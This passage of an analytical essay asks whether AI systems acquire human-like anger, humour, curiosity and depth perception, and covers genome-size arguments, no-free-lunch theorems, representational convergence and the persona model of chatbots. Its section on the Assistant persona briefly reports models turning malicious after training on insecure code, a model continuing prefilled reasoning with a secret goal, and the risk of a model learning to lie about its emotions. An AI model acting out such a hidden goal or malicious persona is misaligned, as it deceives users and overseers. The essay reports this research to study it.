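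Byrnes suggests that in conversation, the arousal can come from embarrassment, confusion, a broken taboo or a threat to someone's status. Most of this laughter has little to do with jokes. He cites the psychologist Robert Provine, whose assistants judged that only 10% to 20% of the remarks people laughed at in public were even remotely humorous. On Byrnes's account, jokes work by making the listener switch quickly between an alarming and a harmless view of a situation. Bodily arousal fades more slowly than thoughts change, so the two signals overlap. Hatzithomas similarly holds that amusement requires a quick shift from serious to less serious, but Byrnes adds a role for the body.

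Byrnes has not found the neurons that would make up this circuit, and he first arrived at the idea by introspection. He also expects critics to accuse him of special pleading, and they would have some reason to. A near miss with a car brings alarm and then safety, yet few people find it funny. Byrnes answers that the feeling of safety comes too late. That may be true, but without a way to measure the two signals, he could say something similar about almost any counterexample. He originally included a third condition, that the animal must be in a social situation. He dropped it after an autistic reader found it puzzling and he concluded that it wrongly implied autistic people never laugh.

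If Byrnes is roughly right, the inherited rule for laughter is short, and most of the inherited content is in the signals that the rule combines. Those signals already have a meaning for the body because they prepare it to fight or to rest. The rule would be easy to program into a computer, but the computer would have no comparable signals for it to combine.

### From raising children to training machines

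Yudkowsky applied evolutionary reasoning of this kind to AI in his book-length essay *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Under the heading "Reinventing Retaliation", he considered whether an AI would hit back at someone who harmed it. A person who gets punched wants revenge without first calculating whether it will help, because natural selection favoured ancestors who retaliated. An AI without that instinct would have to work out that retaliation served its goals. It would then treat retaliation as a tactic to use or drop depending on the circumstances, and would not need to feel resentful.

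In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky argues against the idea that people could make an AI kind by raising it in a loving family. The title comes from a science-fiction story in which a captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He pries a lever off its bridge and installs it on his own ship, which can then do the same. In Yudkowsky's comparison, a parent's kindness is the lever and the child's brain is the machinery. An insult would also be a lever. People overlook the machinery because it is always there, whereas they see the lever move.

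The argument depends on the premise that a conditional response takes more inherited complexity than an unconditional one. An animal that grows fur only when it is cold needs everything that an always-furry animal needs, plus a temperature sensor and a connection from the sensor to the fur. Yudkowsky holds that human responses to upbringing are conditional in this way. Children who hear a jumble of languages with no consistent grammar develop a creole that has one, so they cannot simply be copying what they hear. He considers resentment at low status another conditional response, and writes that "for an AI, the response would have to be explicitly programmed".

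The premise is reasonable for fur, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The premise shows that a conditional response needs more machinery, which must come from somewhere. Yudkowsky considers two sources in the essay, natural selection and a programmer writing code "line by line", but training is a third. Modern networks contain enormous numbers of conditional responses that no programmer wrote, including responses to rudeness. Yudkowsky was right that contact with people does nothing to a machine that has no way of responding to it, but he gave no good reason to think that training could not produce that ability.

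He returned to the fur coat in a chatroom conversation with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, published in 2023. They discuss why most punished children come to feel that stealing is wrong, when they could have learned only to avoid getting caught. Yudkowsky answers that children are born with a list of parts that a conscience can be built from, and that upbringing selects among them. Alexander offers an explanation that doesn't need special parts. A five-year-old tries both "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught", but is so bad at judging when he'll get caught that the second rule keeps failing, so he settles on the first and never revisits it.

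Yudkowsky replies with the Soviet Union's failure to raise selfless "new Soviet" people and with the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule has been broken. They do much better when the rule is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers, even if the logic is the same. The usual evolutionary explanation is an inborn cheat detector. But adults have had decades of practice with cheats and hardly any with lettered cards, so either instinct or experience could explain the result. The Soviet example shows at most that people are not infinitely malleable.

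Alexander also doubts that every universal human tendency needed its own adaptation. His example is motivated reasoning, the habit of believing what is comfortable. A brain that learns from reward will repeat what felt good and avoid what felt bad, such as looking at a bank statement. It may learn to avoid unwelcome thoughts in the same way. Evolution might have strengthened this tendency, but it could have arisen without that help. Yudkowsky accepts most of this, though he still calls motivated reasoning built-in. He says that evolution assembled it in the easiest way from existing parts.

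This concession implies that a trait can be universal without needing dedicated machinery. If motivated reasoning is a by-product of learning from reward, machines that learn from reward might have it too. This does not show that anger or humour would emerge in the same way, and nobody in the exchange proposes a general algorithm that would produce the anger programme or the laughter circuit as a by-product.

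### Seven and a half megabytes

Alexander asks why gradient descent should produce anything so different from evolution. Yudkowsky answers by estimating how much information the genome holds about the brain's wiring. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. He supposes that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest concerns the brain's wiring, which leaves 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so there is one bit for every 1.7 million connections.

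Both percentages are guesses, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. Even if the entire genome did nothing but wire the brain, each bit would still have to cover about 17,000 connections. A more basic problem is that megabytes may be the wrong measure. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) reports that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm, though many biologists have thought of it that way. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller points out, in a discussion of his essay *The heritability of human values*, that genes need not encode anything the environment reliably supplies. A child will always encounter solid objects that fall when dropped, so the child can learn much of physics from experience. The 7.5-megabyte figure is best read as a rough measure of how little the genes can specify.

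In Yudkowsky's view, this shortage of space shaped human emotions. Evolution changes the genome one random mutation at a time, and each useful change may need hundreds of generations to spread, so evolution favours small additions to existing machinery. For example, people who do each other favours need to know what others would like. Human brains already predicted other people by, in effect, pretending to be them. A small further change made people feel some of what they imagined the other person feeling, so they wince when a rock lands on someone else's foot. People ended up with a broad disposition to care about others because the genome had no room for a long list of situations in which caring is useful.

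Gradient descent has no such shortage, since it adjusts every weight in the network directly. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection encodes in a thousand generations. A network could therefore store separate responses to very many situations where evolution had to produce a general disposition, such as real friendliness. By the same reasoning, a network that had to deal with slights could learn how to respond to each kind without acquiring a general tendency to resent them. The supplement suggests that the language models of 2024 were probably, for the most part, huge collections of fairly shallow patterns of this kind, but adds that this was already harder to say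 of the models of 2025.

Comparing a genome with a network's weights is not quite fair. A person's genes correspond more closely to the code that sets up and trains a network, which is also short, and the trained weights correspond to the connections in an adult brain. Alexander makes a similar point in the conversation when he realises that he has been mixing up evolution and childhood, two learning processes that happen in humans at different times and by different methods. In an AI, a single process does both jobs. A child's brain also has plenty of room to learn separate responses, so lack of space can explain only the inherited part of human emotion. The two starting points still have very different origins, because natural selection tuned the human one over millions of years of living among rivals, relatives and cheats, while developers choose theirs mainly because it trains well.

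### What genes can point to

A small genome is also a problem for nativists, who need it to contain a good deal about provocations and other social matters. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner raised a related difficulty that concerns location more than size. People learn concepts such as death or status from experience, and each brain probably stores them in a somewhat different place. Genes that acted before this learning could not wire up a circuit that responds to the thought of death, because they could not specify in advance which neurons would carry that thought. Engineers have the same problem with an untrained network. They cannot write code that will read off the trained network's estimate of how many trees there are, because they don't know where its concept of a tree will form.

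Genes can, however, connect circuits to the senses, since the nerve cells leading from the eye are in a predictable place. Turner accepts that there could be an inborn detector for cute faces. He rejects the idea of an inborn circuit that detects when a person believes they are being scammed and makes them want to punish the scammer. Such a circuit would be nearly the same as the anger programme of Sell, Tooby and Cosmides. He put the chance that several interesting mental events are directly accessible to the genome at 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion with a colleague, and then lowered it to 3%.

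Commenters on Turner's essay suggested ways round the problem. One argued that evolution built circuits for regulating the body long before the cortex, and that newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting what those circuits will do. Their concepts therefore become tied to bodily states without first having to be located. For example, the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a bodily fear response. Another commenter proposed that a crude inborn detector stands in for the concept until learning has caught up, as in chicks, where almost any large moving thing nearby can set off imprinting. The commenter thought that anger works similarly, and cited people's anger at inanimate objects as the kind of mistake a crude detector would make. Turner asked what the detector for being cheated could be, and said that every one he tried to imagine seemed implausible.

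Byrnes, whose work influenced Turner's argument, takes a position in between. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, he agrees that genes cannot connect a fear circuit to the particular neurons that will later represent death. But he objects to calling the inherited reward circuitry crude. He estimates that describing it would take perhaps thousands of lines of simplified code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. If people do have a specific fear of death, he thinks genes could have produced it, but only indirectly, by influencing what people learn.

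His laughter circuit avoids Turner's difficulty because the cortex recognises the joke, using learned concepts, and the circuit responds only to the arousal and calm that follow. Anger, as Sell, Tooby and Cosmides describe it, is much harder to specify in this way because it depends on what another person gained and knew. The inherited part may be only a readiness to push back against pain, restraint or the loss of something wanted, which people later learn to direct at those who wrong them. Adult anger would then be largely learned, but a machine would still need some counterpart to the simple reactions from which that anger develops.

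### Whether something else could do the same work

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (2025), another part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that effective minds need the functions that curiosity, boredom and humour serve, but not the traits themselves. If so, capability alone is no reason to expect these traits in a machine.

Curiosity makes people investigate things whose usefulness they cannot foresee. An AI could instead estimate the *value of information*, the amount by which knowing an answer would improve its decisions. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of situation *s*, and *U*(*a*, *s*) is how good the result of action *a* would be in that situation, then

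value of information = Σₛ *p*(*s*) maxₐ *U*(*a*, *s*) − maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*).

The first term is the expected result of choosing after learning the answer, and the second is the best expected result of choosing without it. Suppose a discoloured patch of ground has a 1% chance of hiding treasure worth 1,000, and digging costs 20. Digging blindly loses 10 on average, so it is better to walk on and get 0. Someone who could find out first would dig only when the treasure was there, for an average gain of 0.01 × 980 = 9.8, so checking with a metal detector is worthwhile if it costs less than 9.8. This calculation does not depend on anyone enjoying finding things out. When the benefits are hard to foresee, an AI could go by how often similar investigations had been useful before.

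The essay treats boredom the same way. A system that doesn't dislike repetition can still work out how long to keep trying new options before it settles on the best one so far. The argument about humour is weaker. Because scientists still disagree about what humour evolved to do, the essay infers that its role must have been very specific and shaped by many accidents. But without knowing what humour does, we can't be sure that something unlike it would do the same job equally well.

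The essay does not discuss anger, though the 2001 argument about retaliation has the same form. An AI can calculate when punishing someone would prevent further harm. But the economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that anger is useful partly because it overrides calculation. A thief is more likely to rob someone who would sensibly write off the loss than someone who would spend a year and a fortune on revenge. An AI could get the same benefit by publicly committing itself to retaliate, without being provoked into it. Deterrence may therefore require a willingness to punish at a loss, which is one part of human anger, but not the rest.

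The argument is mostly about a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, which could examine its own motives and replace inefficient ones. A network in training can't choose its motives, and gradient descent may find a rough habit of poking at unfamiliar things more easily than an accurate calculation. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* partly allows for this, granting that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own exploratory drives. It predicts that those drives would differ from human curiosity. The argument removes one reason to expect human-like curiosity or humour in a machine, the idea that intelligence requires them, but doesn't rule them out. It therefore bears on the task-demand route and hardly at all on imitation.

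### Systems trained on human writing

Most of these arguments are older than modern language models or were about something else. Tooby and colleagues wrote about people. In his essays of 2001 and 2008, Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that engineers program, or one they program and then bring up like a child. His discussion of genomes with Alexander is about whether an AI would learn from reward and punishment as a child does. None of these arguments covers what a network might pick up by learning to predict billions of pages written by people who get angry and find things funny.

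That omission affects the argument about value more than any other. Value may be absent from what an animal sees and hears, but human writing is full of it, so a model can learn what people value as a set of facts about people. Hume's gap then reappears between knowing what people value and valuing it, because learning that queue-jumping infuriates people does not by itself make a model object to queue-jumping. In the terms used earlier, the argument allows such a model to represent anger and express it convincingly, but gives no reason to expect that anger will govern the model.

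*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that a model trained on text can learn to predict what people say without becoming like them. It compares a language model to someone shut in a box who must predict the conversations of two alien creatures, with trillions of examples to learn from. The person could become very good at this without becoming like the aliens. Likewise, a model doesn't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say, or be friendly to imitate a friend.

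The comparison with drunkenness is helpful but proves less than it seems to. A model that predicts drunk people well has to represent what alcohol does to speech and judgement, and it has to use that representation when it writes a drunk character's lines. It stays sober in the sense that the effect ends when it stops writing the character. But a chatbot plays one character, the assistant, in nearly every conversation. If predicting the assistant's next words involves a representation of anger, that representation could affect the code it writes and the requests it refuses for as long as it plays the part. The nativist argument would then be right that the model inherited no anger, but this would make little practical difference to the user.

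The argument leads to firmer predictions about other systems. A network trained without human text or anything resembling the social life in which anger evolved should show no human-like anger or amusement. In a language model, anger should depend on the role the model is playing. The same model should be able to write both sides of a quarrel, then show no trace of it when the next request is unrelated.

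## Arguments that learning alone can produce human-like traits

No person or machine can learn from data alone. Any set of observations fits many rules that give different predictions for the next case, so a learner also needs an inductive bias, a preference for some rules over others. Mathematicians have proved this in several forms, known as *no-free-lunch theorems*. Nativists and their opponents therefore disagree mainly about how specific the bias has to be. A general preference for simple patterns might be enough to produce human-like traits, or a learner might need something closer to a built-in concept of an insult.

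### What the theorems prove

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves by counting that a learner that treats all possible rules alike can do no better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen. Suppose an unknown rule assigns one of *k* outputs to each of *n* inputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for *m* of the inputs. Exactly *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those rules give each possible output, so the learner has a 1/*k* chance of being right, the same as if it had seen no data.

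In their example the inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. It is natural to guess that the rule simply returns its input, so that 0 gives 0. But the rule

*f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11)

fits just as well if the numbers wrap round after 18, as hours do on a clock, and it gives 9 for an input of 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and each of the 19 possible answers has an equal share of them.

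Evolution cannot supply the missing bias from experience if every possible rule starts out equally common. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with an imaginary, infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule. Every day brings one input, and the creatures that give the wrong output die. After three days, all the survivors give the right answers for 4, 8 and 11. But only one in 19 of them will survive the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first, so selection has not made the population any better at handling new inputs. Real evolution did better because it started with a bias towards simple mechanisms, which molecules form more readily than complicated ones.

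*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes that every procedure for learning purely from data must have some inductive bias. That bias need not concern faces, snakes or cheats. The theorems also give nativists no special support, since natural selection needed a bias too.

### How far a general bias can go

In 1996, David Wolpert proved the best-known version of the no free lunch theorem, that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right on average across all possible yes-or-no problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that nearly all of those problems are random noise. It measures how much pattern data contain by their *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces them. Hardly any strings of ones and zeros can be produced by a much shorter program, and at most one in about 500,000 can be shortened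 by 20 bits. Real data usually compress very well, so a learner that prefers simple patterns has an advantage on almost every problem people care about.

Neural networks seem to have that preference. Goldblum and colleagues found that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 favoured number sequences that short formulas could generate, and that larger versions did so more strongly. Even language models with random weights had a similar bias. The researchers also rearranged tables of data about airline delays and online clicks into images and gave them to vision networks. The networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure.

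Simplicity is hard to define, however. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so someone could choose a language that makes almost anything look simple. They suggest measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* takes many pages to write out, but someone who owns a copy needs only the phrase "the text of *Hamlet*" to find it. Similarly, a human personality might be very complicated for an untrained network but quite simple for one that has already been trained on billions of pages about people.

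Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, uses the success of neural networks to defend a moderate form of empiricism, the view that knowledge comes mainly from experience. He argues that empiricists such as Locke and Hume never believed in a completely blank mind. They took memory and imagination for granted, and denied only that people are born with ideas. Buckner thinks the important feature of an innate mechanism is the range of inputs it handles. A detector that responds only to flies and only makes the tongue dart out is very specific, whereas a memory that can store any experience is general.

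In a 2017 debate, the psychologist Gary Marcus told Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, that these networks were an example of innate knowledge. Their layout assumes that an object remains the same object when it moves across the image. Buckner replies that this assumption is useful for many kinds of data, including some that aren't spatial. The experiment with airline delays and the history of computer vision both support Buckner. Convolutional networks overtook systems with hand-designed features, and networks with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced convolutional networks.

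Some nativists propose a much longer list of innate systems. Buckner quotes one from the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis that includes emotions, dominance, status and norms, all of which are relevant to anger. He thinks such things could be learned using general faculties, among which he includes empathy. But his strongest examples involve recognising objects and playing games, and he remarks that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, did not care whether it won. His argument is convincing for knowledge but hardly addresses the problem of value that Tooby and colleagues raised.

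Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* proposes that people learn all their important mental procedures. In his view, only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout of the brain and a small library of simple circuits are innate. His most striking evidence is an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rerouted ferrets' visual nerves into the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Cannell also expects few specialised modules because the genome is small.

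The ferret experiments show that cortex can adapt to an unfamiliar kind of input, but not how simple the reward machinery is. Byrnes places his laughter circuit in that machinery, which could also contain the crude reactions from which anger develops. Cannell's position is therefore compatible with a good deal of inherited emotion. For machines, it suggests that a network could learn any procedure that anger requires but would not use it without a suitable reward.

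Nativists also object, as Buckner reports, that the solutions networks find are brittle, meaning that they work in situations like those in training but fail in new ones that people and animals handle easily. Brittleness matters here because a disposition is by definition stable. If a chatbot objected to an insult in ordinary wording but ignored the same insult in unusual wording, it would have learned to react to certain phrases rather than to being insulted. Buckner answers that people overestimate their own reliability and that several well-known findings about infants' innate knowledge have failed to replicate. Both points are fair, but neither makes networks less brittle. Each trait has to be tested separately, by changing the wording or the scene and seeing whether the trait persists.

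### Why a good observer makes human mistakes

Some traits might appear in both people and machines because they are good solutions to the same problem. This can be true even of errors. People judge faint patterns to be moving more slowly than bold ones, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) showed that an observer making the best possible use of poor information would make the same error.

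Their observer makes two assumptions: its measurements contain noise, and slow motions are more common than fast ones. It combines them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an expectation in the light of evidence. Suppose, to keep to one dimension, that the expected speeds follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σₚ, and that the observer measures a speed *m* with noise of standard deviation σ. Its best estimate is then

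*v* = *m* · σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ²).

Suppose σₚ is 2 and the measured speed is 10. With noise of 1, the estimate is 10 × 4/5 = 8. With noise of 2, it is 10 × 4/8 = 5. The estimate gets closer to zero as the measurement becomes less reliable.

Contrast matters because the noise affects brightness. When a pattern moves past a point, the brightness there changes, and the observer works out the speed from that change. Halving the contrast halves the change but leaves the noise as it was, so the uncertainty about speed doubles. In the example, this lowers the apparent speed from 8 to 5. The observer misjudges this pattern, but if most things in its world do move slowly, no other way of estimating speed would have a smaller average squared error.

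The same calculation in two dimensions explains mistakes about direction. A thin rhombus sliding sideways seems to move diagonally when it is faint. A straight edge seen through a small window shows only the part of its motion at right angles to the edge, and the edges of a thin rhombus all point in nearly the same direction. A slow diagonal motion therefore fits the measurements almost as well as the true one, and the preference for slow speeds shifts the estimate towards the diagonal. The edges of a fatter rhombus point in more varied directions, so the mistake largely disappears. Weiss and colleagues tested three people on a range of shapes, and the model's predictions fitted their answers very well.

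The model has only one adjustable number, the ratio of σ to σₚ, and changing it a hundredfold left the qualitative predictions for the rhombus intact. However, Weiss and colleagues set the ratio by hand for each experiment, and had no direct evidence that slow motions are more common or that people expect them to be. The model also did not exactly reproduce how apparent speed depends on contrast, though it did better when combined with a more realistic account of how people perceive contrast. In *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, Stocker and Simoncelli (2005) later refined the model to account for how people's judgements vary from trial to trial.

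The explanation does not depend on evolution or a brain. A network trained to estimate speed from noisy video should acquire the same illusion if most of the motion in the video is slow. The illusion should shrink if the video has less noise or faster motion, such as footage from a racing car. A network's errors could therefore be in the same direction as human errors but differ in size.

This argument is much harder to make for anger, because it needs a task to which anger is a good solution. The recalibration theory suggests that one such task is dealing repeatedly with others who will treat you better if you put pressure on them. Predicting the next frame of a video involves no such dealings. The argument is even harder to make for laughter, because if laughter began as a play signal, as Byrnes believes, it would be useful only to a system with someone to play with.

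### Whether different networks converge

If a task has few good solutions, learners with different designs should end up resembling one another. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have argued that harder tasks leave fewer solutions, so networks that master the tasks brains face should work somewhat like brains. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed a broader claim, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even when one network learned from pictures and another from text, because both are learning about the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to people. If brains also represent that world, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains.

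One way to measure the resemblance uses a set of *n* pictures with captions. A vision network processes the pictures and a language model the captions. For each item *i*, researchers list the *k* other items that each network represents most similarly, and call these lists *N*₁(*i*) and *N*₂(*i*). The score is the average overlap,

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*₁(*i*) ∩ *N*₂(*i*)| / *k*.

With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would score about 1%. Other measures compare the overall arrangement of the items, including how far apart they are.

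*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that many of these measures unfairly favour large networks. Wider networks, which have more activations per layer, can score higher even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers to compare, and studies usually report the best match. To correct for this in 204 pairs of networks, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correction lowered the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85.

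Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on which items are close neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected that this comparison changed two things at once, because the overall measures differed from the neighbour measure both in scope and in using exact distances. They joined all the items in each network into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, and counted the links that two trees had in common. This agreement also survived the correction and generally rose with capability, but it weakened when they required the lengths of the links to match as well. Networks thus seem to converge on which items are related across the whole set, but much less on how closely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled what the networks are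 converging on.

These results support the task-demand route for perception, though less strongly than the hypothesis's name suggests. People chose the pictures and wrote the captions, and some of the vision networks had also learned from captions or human labels, so part of the agreement could come from imitation. The results also concern only what networks represent, not how they behave.

### Why predicting text rewards tracking anger

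People write differently when they are angry, and a short calculation shows how much a language model gains from knowing someone's mood. Suppose that angry speakers make their next remark an insult with probability 0.9 and calm speakers with probability 0.1, and that both are equally common. A model that doesn't know the speaker's mood must give an insult a probability of 0.5. Its uncertainty, measured in bits, is

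−0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1.

If it knows the mood, its uncertainty falls to

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47.

The model can infer who is angry from earlier text without being told. If the speaker's mood stays the same and the last remark was an insult, the probability that the speaker is angry rises to 0.9. The probability of another insult is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which leaves about 0.68 bits of uncertainty about whether the next remark will be an insult. After two insults, the uncertainty falls to about 0.50 bits, nearly as low as if the mood were given. Because training reduces this uncertainty, it reinforces whatever in the network helps to infer the mood.

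A model could handle this example by counting insults, without any notion of anger. In real text, however, anger has many signs and consequences, such as shorter sentences, threats to cancel an order and refusals of reasonable offers. Linking ten signs directly to ten consequences takes a hundred connections, but linking them through one internal estimate of anger takes only twenty. A learner with a bias towards simplicity should tend to find the second arrangement, and researchers have found emotion vectors inside language models.

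Predicting how a story continues can require keeping track of what several characters want and know. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story about two former colleagues. The woman wanted the man to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he had been pursuing it himself for months. In the model's continuation, he put his own ambitions first and gave her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of the fact that he wanted the job and she did not know it.

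### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues propose the *persona selection model* to explain why chatbots behave like people. According to this model, a network learns in pretraining to write many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant. Someone talking to a chatbot is mostly talking to this character, much as if the network were writing a story in which the Assistant appeared. Anthropic therefore writes that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that its developers would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

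On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. If an example has the Assistant give a certain answer, the network becomes more likely to write the kind of character who would give it. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code became malicious in other conversations. It also fits a follow-up experiment, in which models trained on the same code did not become malicious in general when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The code alone cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both experiments. But a character who inserts insecure code unasked is probably malicious, while one who writes it on request is doing what the user wants.

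Statements about a character can have the same effect as examples. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this behaviour.

Marks and colleagues expect networks to reuse personas because this is an easy way to produce the answers wanted in post-training, almost all of which a helpful person could have given. They compare this to evolution turning the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. There is also some evidence for this from inside the models. Researchers found a direction in several models' activations that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. It already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful human characters. In another study,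 researchers made the Assistant sarcastic by strengthening a feature that was active when people in the training text were being sarcastic.

The characters can be fictional AIs as well as realistic people. When researchers wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning and mentioned a secret goal, the model continued the text by giving the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. An assistant's anger could likewise come from stories about resentful robots or from human quarrels.

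The account is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour unlike that of any human or fictional character would count against it. But when a model states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, they suggest that the error is a failed attempt to write a competent character. That may be right, though the same explanation would fit many other failures. They are also unsure how complete the account is. Networks that started with random weights have learned to play chess and Go extremely well through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour does not require a persona. If developers do much more post-training, or train models for tasks unlike anything a person does, the resulting behaviour may be based less on human characters.

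### Authors and their characters

An author can write a furious character without being furious. Marks and colleagues accept much of this objection. They are willing to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant but are cautious about attributing them to the network that writes it. They describe a range of possibilities for the network, from a neutral engine that simulates characters and has no aims of its own to an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In either case, a convincing outburst from the Assistant would not show that the network itself was angry.

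But the separation between author and character may not be complete. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant that the model would have to solve a dice problem, and tails that it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It showed a similar preference across many versions of the test, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The Assistant's preferences may influence what the model writes for other characters, or the model may simply have learned to avoid harmful material in any context, which would be less interesting. The test did not involve anger, so it does not show that an angry Assistant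 would affect the rest of the network.

The comparison with authors also suggests a way to test whether a language model acquired anger by imitation. Someone who knew anger only from books would know what angry people say and do, but not the effects that writers rarely notice or mention. A model that learned anger by imitation should have the same gaps, and its behaviour should match common beliefs about anger even where those beliefs are wrong. If a model reproduced effects of anger that hardly appear in its training text, imitation would be a poor explanation.

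Post-training makes such tests harder because it can change a model's output without removing the underlying representation. For example, Marks and colleagues warn that if developers train an assistant to say it has no emotions, the network might learn to write a character who has emotions and lies about them.

### What each route predicts

The arguments lead to different expectations for each trait. The last row lists findings that would be evidence that a route does not explain a trait.

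| | Task-demand route | Imitation route | Post-training route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Appears wherever the task depends on distance, even without human data | Vision networks pick up photographers' habits; language models repeat what people write about distance | Changes little unless the reward depends on judging distance |
| Illusions | Errors in the same direction as human ones, growing with noise and varying with the scenes used in training | Textbook answers to famous illusions, even when someone has altered the picture to remove the effect | Fewer errors if the reward favours accurate measurement |
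| Humour | Only where something like play between partners is useful | Familiar kinds of human joke, already present in the base model | A narrower style that suits the people or programs scoring the replies |
| Anger | Only where putting pressure on others earns better treatment | Anger that depends on the role and matches written descriptions of it | More or less expressed anger, depending on what the reward favours |
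| Evidence against | Networks do the task well without the trait | The trait is just as strong in systems trained without human data, or the base model shows no sign of it in any role | The trait is just as strong in the base model when it plays the same role |

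## Depth perception in networks never taught depth

Researchers have tested the task-demand route's prediction about depth by looking for representations of distance in image generators and in networks trained on unlabelled photographs or video, or on several views of the same place. Some of these systems had much more help with depth than others, which affects how to interpret their success.

### Why one picture is not enough

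A simple camera with focal length *f* projects a point that lies *X* to the side, *Y* up and *Z* straight ahead to the image position

*x* = *f* · *X*/*Z*, *y* = *f* · *Y*/*Z*.

If *X*, *Y* and *Z* all double, *x* and *y* stay the same. With a 50-millimetre lens, a 1.8-metre-tall person 9 metres away and a 20-centimetre doll 1 metre away both produce an image 10 millimetres high. Besides the overall scale, geometry alone leaves a separate distance unknown at every pixel. Each pixel fixes only the direction the light came from, so every visible point could move along its own line of sight without changing the photograph.

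People settle on one interpretation by using cues, which rest on assumptions about what scenes are usually like. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) describes six. Occlusion (near objects hiding parts of far ones), perspective and texture came up earlier. The other three are height in the picture, familiar size, and shadows. The farther away an object on the ground is, the closer to the horizon it appears. Anyone who knows how big cars are can tell that a tiny image of one probably shows a distant car. Shadows help to show where objects are and which way they face. The cues provide different kinds of information. For example, occlusion shows only which of two objects is nearer, while familiar size can give a distance in metres.

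A second view removes much of the ambiguity. If the camera moves sideways by a distance *B*, the image of a stationary point shifts by *f* · *B*/*Z*, so near things shift more than far ones. Two eyes constantly provide such a pair of views, and so does walking.

### An image generator trained on flat pictures

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) was an early and influential search for depth perception that had not been designed into an image generator. The researchers studied the first version of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Its developers trained it on captioned images without any depth information. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over 15 steps in this experiment.

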